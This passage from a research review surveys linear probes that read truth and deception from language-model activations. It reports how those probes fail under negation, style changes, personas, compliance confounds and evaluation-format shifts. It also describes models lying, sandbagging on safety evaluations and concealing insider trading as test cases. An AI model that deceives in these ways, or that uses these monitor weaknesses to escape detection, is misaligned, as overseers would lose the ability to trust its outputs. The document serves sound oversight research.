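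The mixed-fitted probe may also be reading only a copy of the bit, because the prompt states it. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit. One said that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. Some prompts reversed the rule, so neither the numbers nor the rule alone gave the answer. On an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is good evidence against simple copying. But the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly, and the ally-fitted probe fell only to 0.374. Three attempts to use reward to train models to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed, so the near-zero scores come only from prompts that state the bit.

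Even a perfect readout doesn't show that the model uses the direction. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the mixed-fitted direction to the activations at layer 32 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation vector. In the instructed Gemma model, Jayabahu added varying amounts of each direction on rival trials where the true bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed-fitted direction and from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted one. The ally-fitted direction was the worse truth detector but had more influence on the answer, which would make sense if it partly encodes the answer.

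All of these results come from variants of one game with single-token answers. The argument about labels applies wherever two labels agree on all the fitting data, but it is unknown how often such agreement leads to an inverted probe in long conversations.

### Probes fitted without labels

Fitting a probe without any truth labels might seem to avoid the problem. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and subtracts the average activation of each group to remove the effect of the final word. It then looks for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise

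(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

summed over the questions. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that properties other than truth also satisfy this condition. Take any yes/no property h of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, and write it as 1 or 0. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then zero, and the second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities always is. Every such property therefore achieves the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find any particular one. Which property training finds depends on the activations and the optimiser.

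Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that unsupervised methods often find the most prominent feature. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised methods they tried on Chinchilla-70B then fell to 50% accuracy on whether a review was positive, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers caution that the probes may not have represented her opinion, and may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one at the end of the prompt. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments.

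CCS's predictions were also similar to those of principal component analysis, which takes the direction of largest variance in the differences between the two versions. This suggests the consistency condition contributes little. Without labels, the size of a feature in the activations matters even more than it did in the pairwise contests.

In Mallen and colleagues' models, CCS probes fitted on Alice's easy questions recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Probes fitted on Alice and Bob prompts together recovered only 15%, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose the sign. Mixing contexts helped Jayabahu's probes because the rival trials came with truth labels, which CCS doesn't use for fitting.

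Later work has improved the method without removing the ambiguity. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as a problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point, but it performs similarly to the original. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the examples by their most prominent features and normalises each group separately, so that distractions such as an added word should cancel out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. This did no better than chance when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun. The ambiguity also affects training a model to report what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*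 that the model may instead learn to give answers that humans would judge true.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only from an easier task, such as comparing numbers. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while changing the solution's grammatical tense lowered it by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

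Combining many probes helped in some of these tests but not reliably, and limited trials of cluster normalisation didn't change the conclusion. Canavan and colleagues point out that people would use such methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against, so a probe that had learned to detect political leaning could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

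## How truth and lie-detection probes transfer between datasets

Researchers often test truth and deception probes on datasets that other people built for other purposes. They fit a probe on one dataset and score it on the rest without retraining. Repeating this with each dataset as the training set gives a transfer matrix, a table with one AUROC for every pair of training and test sets.

These tests are closer to real deployment than tests with a deliberately planted confound. But a drop in AUROC doesn't show what caused it. Two datasets of lies can differ in topic, format, whether the model wrote the text or only read it, what counts as a lie, and which layer represents lying best, and usually several of these differ at once. Refitting the probe on the test dataset shows whether the information is still there, but not which difference caused the drop. A high score can also mislead, because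 the two datasets may share a confound.

### From simple facts to strategic deception

The best evidence for transfer comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its training data pair the same factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. Because the wording of the statement is the same under both instructions, the probe can only learn how the instruction changed the activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that drops the last five tokens of each statement, so the text might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

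The tests were very different from these facts. In one, a model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues give AUROCs above 0.96 for such tests, and Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. A probe that had only learned quirks of short factual sentences could hardly score this well. It could still have learned something else that accompanies deception in both tests, such as role-play. The probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

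The result also doesn't hold for every model. When Natarajan and colleagues fitted a probe with the same pair of instructions on Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC was 0.518 on sandbagging and averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes fitted on each dataset separately reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the information. The two studies differ in more than model size, so size may not explain the gap.

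### Why probes invert on negated statements

Researchers understand the failure on negated statements better than most other transfer failures. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on only affirmative sentences to recognise true statements from a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on the same sentences with "not" inserted, and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in data like the training data. Linear probes trained only on affirmative sentences fail in the same way.

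Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The direction t_P does so for affirmative statements but points the other way for negated ones.

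The product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So t_P can be read as marking whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims. In affirmative statements, τp always agrees with truth, which is another case of perfect aliasing.

The calculation from the pairwise feature contests applies here too. A difference-of-means probe fitted on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the true and false means differ along t_G − t_P, so the gap between their scores is proportional to

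(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe inverts if t_P is longer than t_G, and separates nothing if they are equally long.

Whether t_G or t_P is longer depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each explained about 0.33. By the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P and the probe worked on negated statements. The formula predicts this order. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing and isn't a fixed property of how it represents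 truth.

The probe's AUROC on held-out affirmative statements was already nearly perfect at layer 4, so nobody could have used that score to rule out the bad layers.

Bürger and colleagues solved this problem by estimating t_G from affirmative and negated statements together. The resulting direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier built on the two directions and trained only on simple factual statements was also 94% accurate at detecting lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

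Probes still have difficulty with statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues tested arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and claims about how many cities in a list of five are in Germany. Probes could read the truth of these statements only much later in the network than for simple facts, and adding just a few steps made transfer worse. The model may not compute whether such statements are true, in which case no choice of training data would help the probe.

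### Lies told for different reasons

Truth means the same thing in affirmative and negated sentences, but lies vary more. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *Liars' Bench* from lies produced by open-weight models, and organised them by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kretschmar and colleagues found that the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues can fail to generalise. Detectors had particular trouble with lies that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript alone.

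In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four parts of the benchmark with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic regression probe at two depths in the network and for probes fitted on half of each test dataset.

| Type of lie | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Fitted on the test dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
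| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column isn't strictly comparable, because its probes read activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. But it suggests that most of the information was available.

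An AUROC of 0.13 is a clear inversion, so some feature that correlated with honesty in the training data probably correlates with lying here. That feature may be caution, since a model that denies having dangerous knowledge sounds like one that politely refuses a harmful request. This is a guess that a transfer score can't confirm.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the deeper probe detected 99% of the lies in the first row and none of those in the last. A monitor tested only on the first kind would have looked excellent. More flexible probes didn't help much. One that also uses products of features averaged 0.42 over the four datasets and both depths, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

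### Changes of style and changes of layer

Kumar (not the Kumar of the planted-confound experiments) had four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters answer 1,000 factual questions, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to give false answers. Probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on held-out answers. Kumar then changed only the answer style, telling the models to use one of eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang or sarcasm. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 for the middle two, and 0.485 for the largest. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the stylistic cues the probes had learned.

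To test a proposed fix, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and evaluated on the other four. The average on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the fragility and made it worse in the larger models.

Most of the improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 came with a change of layer. The second experiment read the largest model at layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe trained there without varied styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Style-varied training added the remaining 0.062. The 4-billion-parameter model's ordinary probe averaged about the same (0.916), so the largest model no longer appeared less robust even before Kumar added any styles. Style-varied training still looks worthwhile, especially for sarcasm, where it raised the AUROC from 0.793 to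 0.932.

These probes seem to detect the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. On 29 to 41% of the questions, the model gave the right answer despite being told to lie. In the two models that Kumar checked, the probes separated these examples from the honest ones as well as they separated real lies. The style-trained probe may just detect the instruction more robustly.

Transfer to other kinds of deception was poor. In the largest model, a probe fitted on the factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on a benchmark where the model's answer contradicts its separately measured belief. To check whether the choice of layer also explained this, Kumar refitted the probes at the layers that suited the test datasets. The average transfer AUROC fell from 0.602 to 0.574, so changing the layer didn't help. But the six scores in the main transfer matrix average about 0.42, which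 doesn't match the starting figure of 0.602, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues set out to map where truth probes transfer. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
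- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

They added two datasets of lies. The first covers sycophantic lying. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the user's. Each lie is paired with an honest example that has the same question and biography, but in which the user prefers the model's original answer. The second dataset, which they call expectation-inverted, is the dishonest-person dataset from the first section, where true statements count as lies. They also used existing tests of insider trading, sandbagging and role-play.

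| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | The two lying datasets | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |

Probes for the five truth types transferred well to one another and to some of the existing tests. The scores among the five types may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer and the type of probe based on how well probes transferred among them. This choice doesn't explain why the probes failed on the two lying datasets.

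The two failures need different explanations. In the expectation-inverted data the label is reversed, so a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and a low score partly reflects a disagreement about what a lie is. That doesn't explain the failure on sycophantic lies, because the results were about the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, where the sycophantic answer is simply false. Either the model represents this kind of falsehood differently, or the expert's opinion changes what the model treats as true. We can't tell which from the transfer score.

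Some evidence suggests that training a model to be a chat assistant contributes to the poor transfer. With a stronger penalty, probes fitted on the truth types reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but 0.62 in the chat version. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with the stronger penalty.

A single probe fitted on all the datasets together worked well on every one, including the two where the other probes had failed. So at least one direction separates the classes in every dataset, though fitting on a single dataset usually doesn't find it.

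### What the covariance-weighted cosine measures

To explain the transfer matrix, Ying and colleagues compared the directions of the probes. The ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. They therefore weighted it by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which gives what they call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

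Here wₐ is the probe under test and w_b is a probe fitted on the test dataset. A linear fit on this quantity predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

The weighted cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because those scores have covariance wₐᵀΣw_b and variances wₐᵀΣwₐ and w_bᵀΣw_b. The unweighted cosine also counts directions in which the data hardly vary, where the probes can differ with little effect on their scores. The data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so the probes could differ in many such directions.

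Once we see it as a correlation, the R² of 0.98 is much less surprising. A probe fitted on the test dataset is nearly perfect there, so its scores almost determine the labels. Another probe's correlation with those scores therefore largely reflects how well it predicts the labels, which is what AUROC measures.

Three of the four researchers worked out the relation in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026). Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, then

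AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe fitted on the test data separates the classes widely, the weighted cosine approaches s/√(4 + s²). This is exactly the correlation between the tested probe's scores and the labels themselves. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

| Separation s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + cosine/√π |
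|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In this later paper, the relation held for three models and 24 datasets, including some on gender and general language tasks, with an R² of at least 0.93. The R² fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was a difference of means, and to 0.84 in simulations that included very unequal classes. The drop with unequal classes matters for monitoring because deception is presumably rare.

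The weighted cosine can't predict transfer to a new setting, because computing it requires a probe fitted on labelled data from that setting, and anyone with those labels can measure the AUROC directly. The paper suggests using an unsupervised method such as CCS to find the reference direction, but CCS may find a prominent feature other than truth. The measure also doesn't show why two probes disagree, since a confound, a changed representation or a different definition of lying can each lower it. It is mainly useful for showing that truth directions with a cosine near zero need not represent different things.

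### One truth direction or many

That argument is part of a longer dispute over whether models have a single general truth direction. Some researchers, including Bürger and colleagues, report one that works across many topics and sentence types. Others found nearly orthogonal directions for different tasks and inferred that models have separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues propose that both are right, and that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality.

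They support this by removing directions from the activations. The first direction fitted on all the datasets together had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After they removed this and other shared directions, new probes could still classify the dataset they were fitted on but were near chance on most others. When they removed only the directions that predict one truth type, transfer among the remaining types failed for some pairs but not others, which suggests that subsets of the types share directions.

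The joint probe is weaker evidence for a general notion of truth than it may seem. Suppose falsehood moves the activations along d₁ in one dataset and along d₂, at right angles to it, in another. A probe fitted on either dataset is at chance on the other, but d₁ + d₂ works on both, even though the datasets share no direction for falsehood. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions could be sums of this kind. The joint probe also had to count true statements as lies in the expectation-inverted data, so it can't be detecting literal truth alone. When they added the directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, most domain-specific ones made the model favour correct answers slightly more, whereas the general one had the opposite effect. However, the test questions were all factual, which gives an advantage to directions fitted on facts.

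For monitoring, it matters more whether a probe fitted on known kinds of deception catches a new kind. More varied training data seem to help. Ying and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2024) got robust transfer between tasks by training on more than 40 datasets, but warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained probes.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching the probe to the expected type of deception instead of seeking a universal detector. They wrote separate pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment and bluffing, and added seven control pairs. They then fitted a probe on each pair.

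| Probe for Gemma-2-9B | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper estimate because they chose each dataset's probe by its score on that dataset, so some of the advantage must be luck. But when they chose the probe on one half of a dataset, it came first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance. On test data they generated for each type, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8. Matching therefore probably helps if the type is known in advance, but even the best-matched probes score far below the 0.993 or more that probes fitted on most of the test datasets achieved.

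In their main analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of factual statements for 2.5%. They infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive. Kumar's results suggest a more modest reading, that the probes detect which instruction the model received. The choice of layer accounted for only 2.7%, but they compared just three layers, none of them early, so this doesn't conflict with the inversion Poulis and colleagues found at early layers.

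The largest gain was on a dataset in which models are under pressure to lie about facts they know. The generic probe scored below chance there, with an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe for lying under pressure reached 0.697. In one example, the model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the generic probe flagged its truthful answer about a software fault as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the expectation-inverted data. Von Klinski and colleagues built datasets that test such explanations directly.

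### Choosing the directions before fitting

If activations contain both general and dataset-specific directions, one could try fitting a probe only on the general ones. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted probes on role-play deception and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets, one where the model reports on its trade and one where it is asked to confirm its account. They kept the 100 highest-variance principal components of the training activations.

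They first used the test labels to choose components. At each step, a search added the component that most improved AUROC on the test dataset, while the probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

| Test dataset | Probe on all activations | Components chosen with test labels | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
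| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

On the third dataset the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The search shows that role-play data can give the right weights once someone has picked the right components. It isn't a usable method, because it needs the test labels, and anyone who has those could fit a probe on them directly.

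Simple rules for choosing the components without those labels failed. Choosing the components with the largest variance worked much worse on both datasets in the table, and choosing those the role-play probe weighted most heavily was no better than using all the activations. The components that best separate honest from deceptive role-play apparently contain a lot of information specific to role-play.

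Using a language model to choose the components worked better. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave it the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would generalise. They kept the 19 components that got the top score in two separate runs, which closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided choice for insider-trading reports and 25% for sandbagging. The method needs no labels from the new setting and no list of suspected confounds. But the evidence so far comes from one model and one training dataset, and an AUROC of 0.662 on sandbagging is still too low for a useful monitor.

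## Tests that reverse or hold fixed a suspected confound

A poor transfer score doesn't show which difference between the datasets caused it, so researchers who suspect a particular confound build test sets that reverse it or hold it fixed. In a reversed test, the confound points to the wrong label in every example. In a matched test, the confound is the same in both classes, so it can neither help nor hurt the probe.

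### What each design can show

Suppose a probe's score is

score = ατ + βc + noise

where τ is the target and c the confound, both +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If c always equals τ in the training data, the two classes' average scores differ by 2(α + β). In a matched test they differ by 2α, and in a reversed test by 2(α − β). The formula AUROC = Φ(s/√2) from the previous section gives these results:

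| Probe | α | β | As in training | Matched | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly target | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Mostly confound | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Confound only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The "mostly target" and "mostly confound" probes score the same on the matched test, but only the "mostly target" probe still predicts correctly when the correlation is reversed. The reversed test, in turn, can't distinguish the "mostly confound" probe, which uses the target, from the "confound only" probe, which doesn't. Inverted predictions therefore show that the confound outweighs the target in the probe's output, but not that the probe ignores the target.

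Both designs also assume that researchers can change the confound without changing the target.

### Test questions and ordinary requests

Some researchers use probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. They usually fit the probes on benchmark questions and chat requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied format and purpose separately. The table shows the share of prompts that two probes for Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation.

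| Prompts | Intended label | Fitted on the first two rows | Fitted on all four rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | 0% | 100% |

The standard probe, fitted on the first two rows, got nearly all the conflicting examples wrong. It classed almost none of the user requests as evaluation after another model rewrote them in formal academic language without the benchmark template, so it seems to respond to layout rather than tone. Rewriting can also easily introduce errors into a reversed test. Some rewritten questions accidentally included an answer, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe classed only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

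However, the intended labels depend on where a prompt came from. A user request that now has four answer options is arguably a test question, and the first line of a conversation contains no sign that it came from a benchmark. The probe fitted on all four groups may also have learned to recognise the four sources, since Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same sources. The probe classed none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, which suggests that it hadn't learned to detect evaluation in general.

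### Personas that contradict the facts

Von Klinski and colleagues applied the reversed design to lie detection. They told three models to play 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a character from Orwell's *1984*, and asked yes/no questions on which the persona's view contradicts the facts. From each model, they kept two answers to each of 1,486 questions, one in character and one as the ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers.

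The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round. One could reasonably object that a probe isn't wrong to follow the persona's beliefs. The researchers chose the definition because such falsehoods can mislead users whatever the model's reason.

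In this dataset, the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Llama 3.3 70B also assigned a higher probability to the true answer in 83% of pairs. The researchers therefore made a shared-persona version in which both answers follow the same persona prompt. For example, the prompt asks for a staunch conspiracy theorist, the question is about the 1969 Moon landing, and one answer says the landing was real while the other says the government filmed it on a set. This version holds the prompt fixed and reverses two other confounds, because the true answer is now the improbable one and breaks character.

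Since the shared-persona version reverses both at once, they also built three smaller tests, each aimed at one suspected confound:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which false answers earn points. After sixteen rounds of mostly false answers, the question is whether 11 is a prime number, and the model now finds "No" more probable than "Yes".
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree. The true answer is 42, and the false answer matches Nora's belief.
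- **Compliance.** The system prompt requires an integer in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require parentheses, so the type of bracket doesn't reveal the label.

The researchers rebuilt nine probes from earlier work. Cooney and colleagues ask "Did you lie?" after each answer and probe the activations at the model's yes or no. Cundy and Gleave fitted their probe on truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompts. Two others use Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction pairs and role-play scenarios, and another uses Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements in chat format. The table gives AUROCs for these five on Llama 3.3 70B.

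| Probe fitted on | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Factual statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |

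Unnatural text, meaning text the model wouldn't have written itself, doesn't alone explain the follow-up probe's fall from 0.901 to 0.328. The researchers put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is unnatural, and the probe still scored 0.991. That score doesn't show that the probe detects truth, because all three confounds agree with truth under the assistant prompt.

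Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance on compliance. The exception scored 0.956 there but only 0.196 on the original persona data, so it seems to be mostly a reversed probe. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many probes strongly track compliance because it correlates with truth in their training data. But this can't explain every failure, since one of the eight was fitted on bare factual statements, without any instructions, and still scored 0.070. Perhaps the model represents false statements and badly formatted answers in similar ways, as things it shouldn't have said. If so, a probe could fail this test even if truth and compliance were uncorrelated in its training data.

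The three smaller tests only partly explain the shared-persona results. The probe fitted on answers to the same prompt did worst on compliance, yet it was among the best on the shared-persona data, where the true answer also disobeys the prompt. Following a formatting rule and staying in character may be different features. That probe's compliance score also varied between models with the same training data, from 0.032 on Llama to 0.355 on Gemma 4 and 0.989 on Gemma 3. Passing one of these tests on one model is therefore poor evidence that a probe trained the same way will pass on another.

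### Fitting a probe on answers that break an instruction

Von Klinski and colleagues also fitted their own probe. A third of its training examples contain an instruction such as "No matter the question, always answer with No", followed by a question such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. They added both "Yes" and "No" as answers and labelled each by whether it was correct. The correct answer always breaks the instruction, and the models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the incorrect answer. The other two thirds of the examples are affirmative and negated factual statements.

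Like Jayabahu's mixed fitting, this separates two labels that otherwise agree. But it doesn't require examples of the model producing deceptive answers on its own, because the researchers wrote both answers.

On Llama, this probe scored 1.000 on all three smaller tests. The likelihood and compliance scores are partly a result of the training examples, which reverse those same two confounds by design. The persona-belief score is somewhat stronger evidence, since none of the training examples mention a character's private beliefs. The shared-persona score of 0.976 is probably the most informative, because the training examples contained no personas, although a true answer goes against the prompt in that test too.

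The researchers also changed the old statement probe into the new one step by step, keeping the same two topics throughout:

| Version | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, read at the last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With answers that break an instruction | 0.975 | 1.000 |

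Most of the improvement on the shared-persona data came from reading a different token, which is unrelated to removing a confound. The instruction-breaking answers account for nearly all of the improvement on compliance and a smaller improvement on the personas.

The new probe had an average AUROC of at least 0.900 on the persona data for all three models, which none of the earlier probes did. It did worse on fictional personas. On Gemma 3, its shared-persona AUROC was only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that models may have learned facts about such well-described worlds together with facts about the real one. All the tests used single-turn conversations in which the system prompt assigned the role, so they don't show what happens when a model drifts into a persona over a long conversation.

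### Lies and honest denials in the same words

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used the matched design on one part of Liars' Bench, in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

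To find directions without using labelled lies, the researchers had each model play deceptive and honest roles and computed difference-of-means directions between groups of roles. One direction, which contrasted roles that deny what they know with honest roles, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and honest answers) of 0.910. But it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and almost none of the honest claims to know the answer. It was detecting denials rather than lies, and its balanced accuracy was high only because honest denials are rare.

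The matched test keeps only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, these are 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The probe can't use wording to separate them, but the replies still follow different questions, so any direction that reflects the questions may separate the two groups. To account for this, Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies. The random band is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs, and a direction counts as evidence only if it scores above the band's upper edge.

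On Llama, the upper edge of the band for random directions was an AUROC of 0.733. If the two groups had the same distribution of activations, sampling error would put it at about 0.58 for groups of this size. The band is probably wider because activations vary far more along some directions than others. If the high-variance directions happen to separate the two sets of questions, many random directions will too. On the whole hazardous-knowledge dataset, the band extended to 0.926, so even the AUROC of 0.912 that one of the role-play directions reached isn't good evidence there.

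Al Zami and colleagues also built a knowledge direction that needs no role-play. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer, and put the same denials after both kinds. The direction is the difference of means between the two groups, so the wording of the denials can't affect it.

| Model | Lies / honest denials | Best role-play direction | Knowledge direction | Upper edge of random band |
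|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
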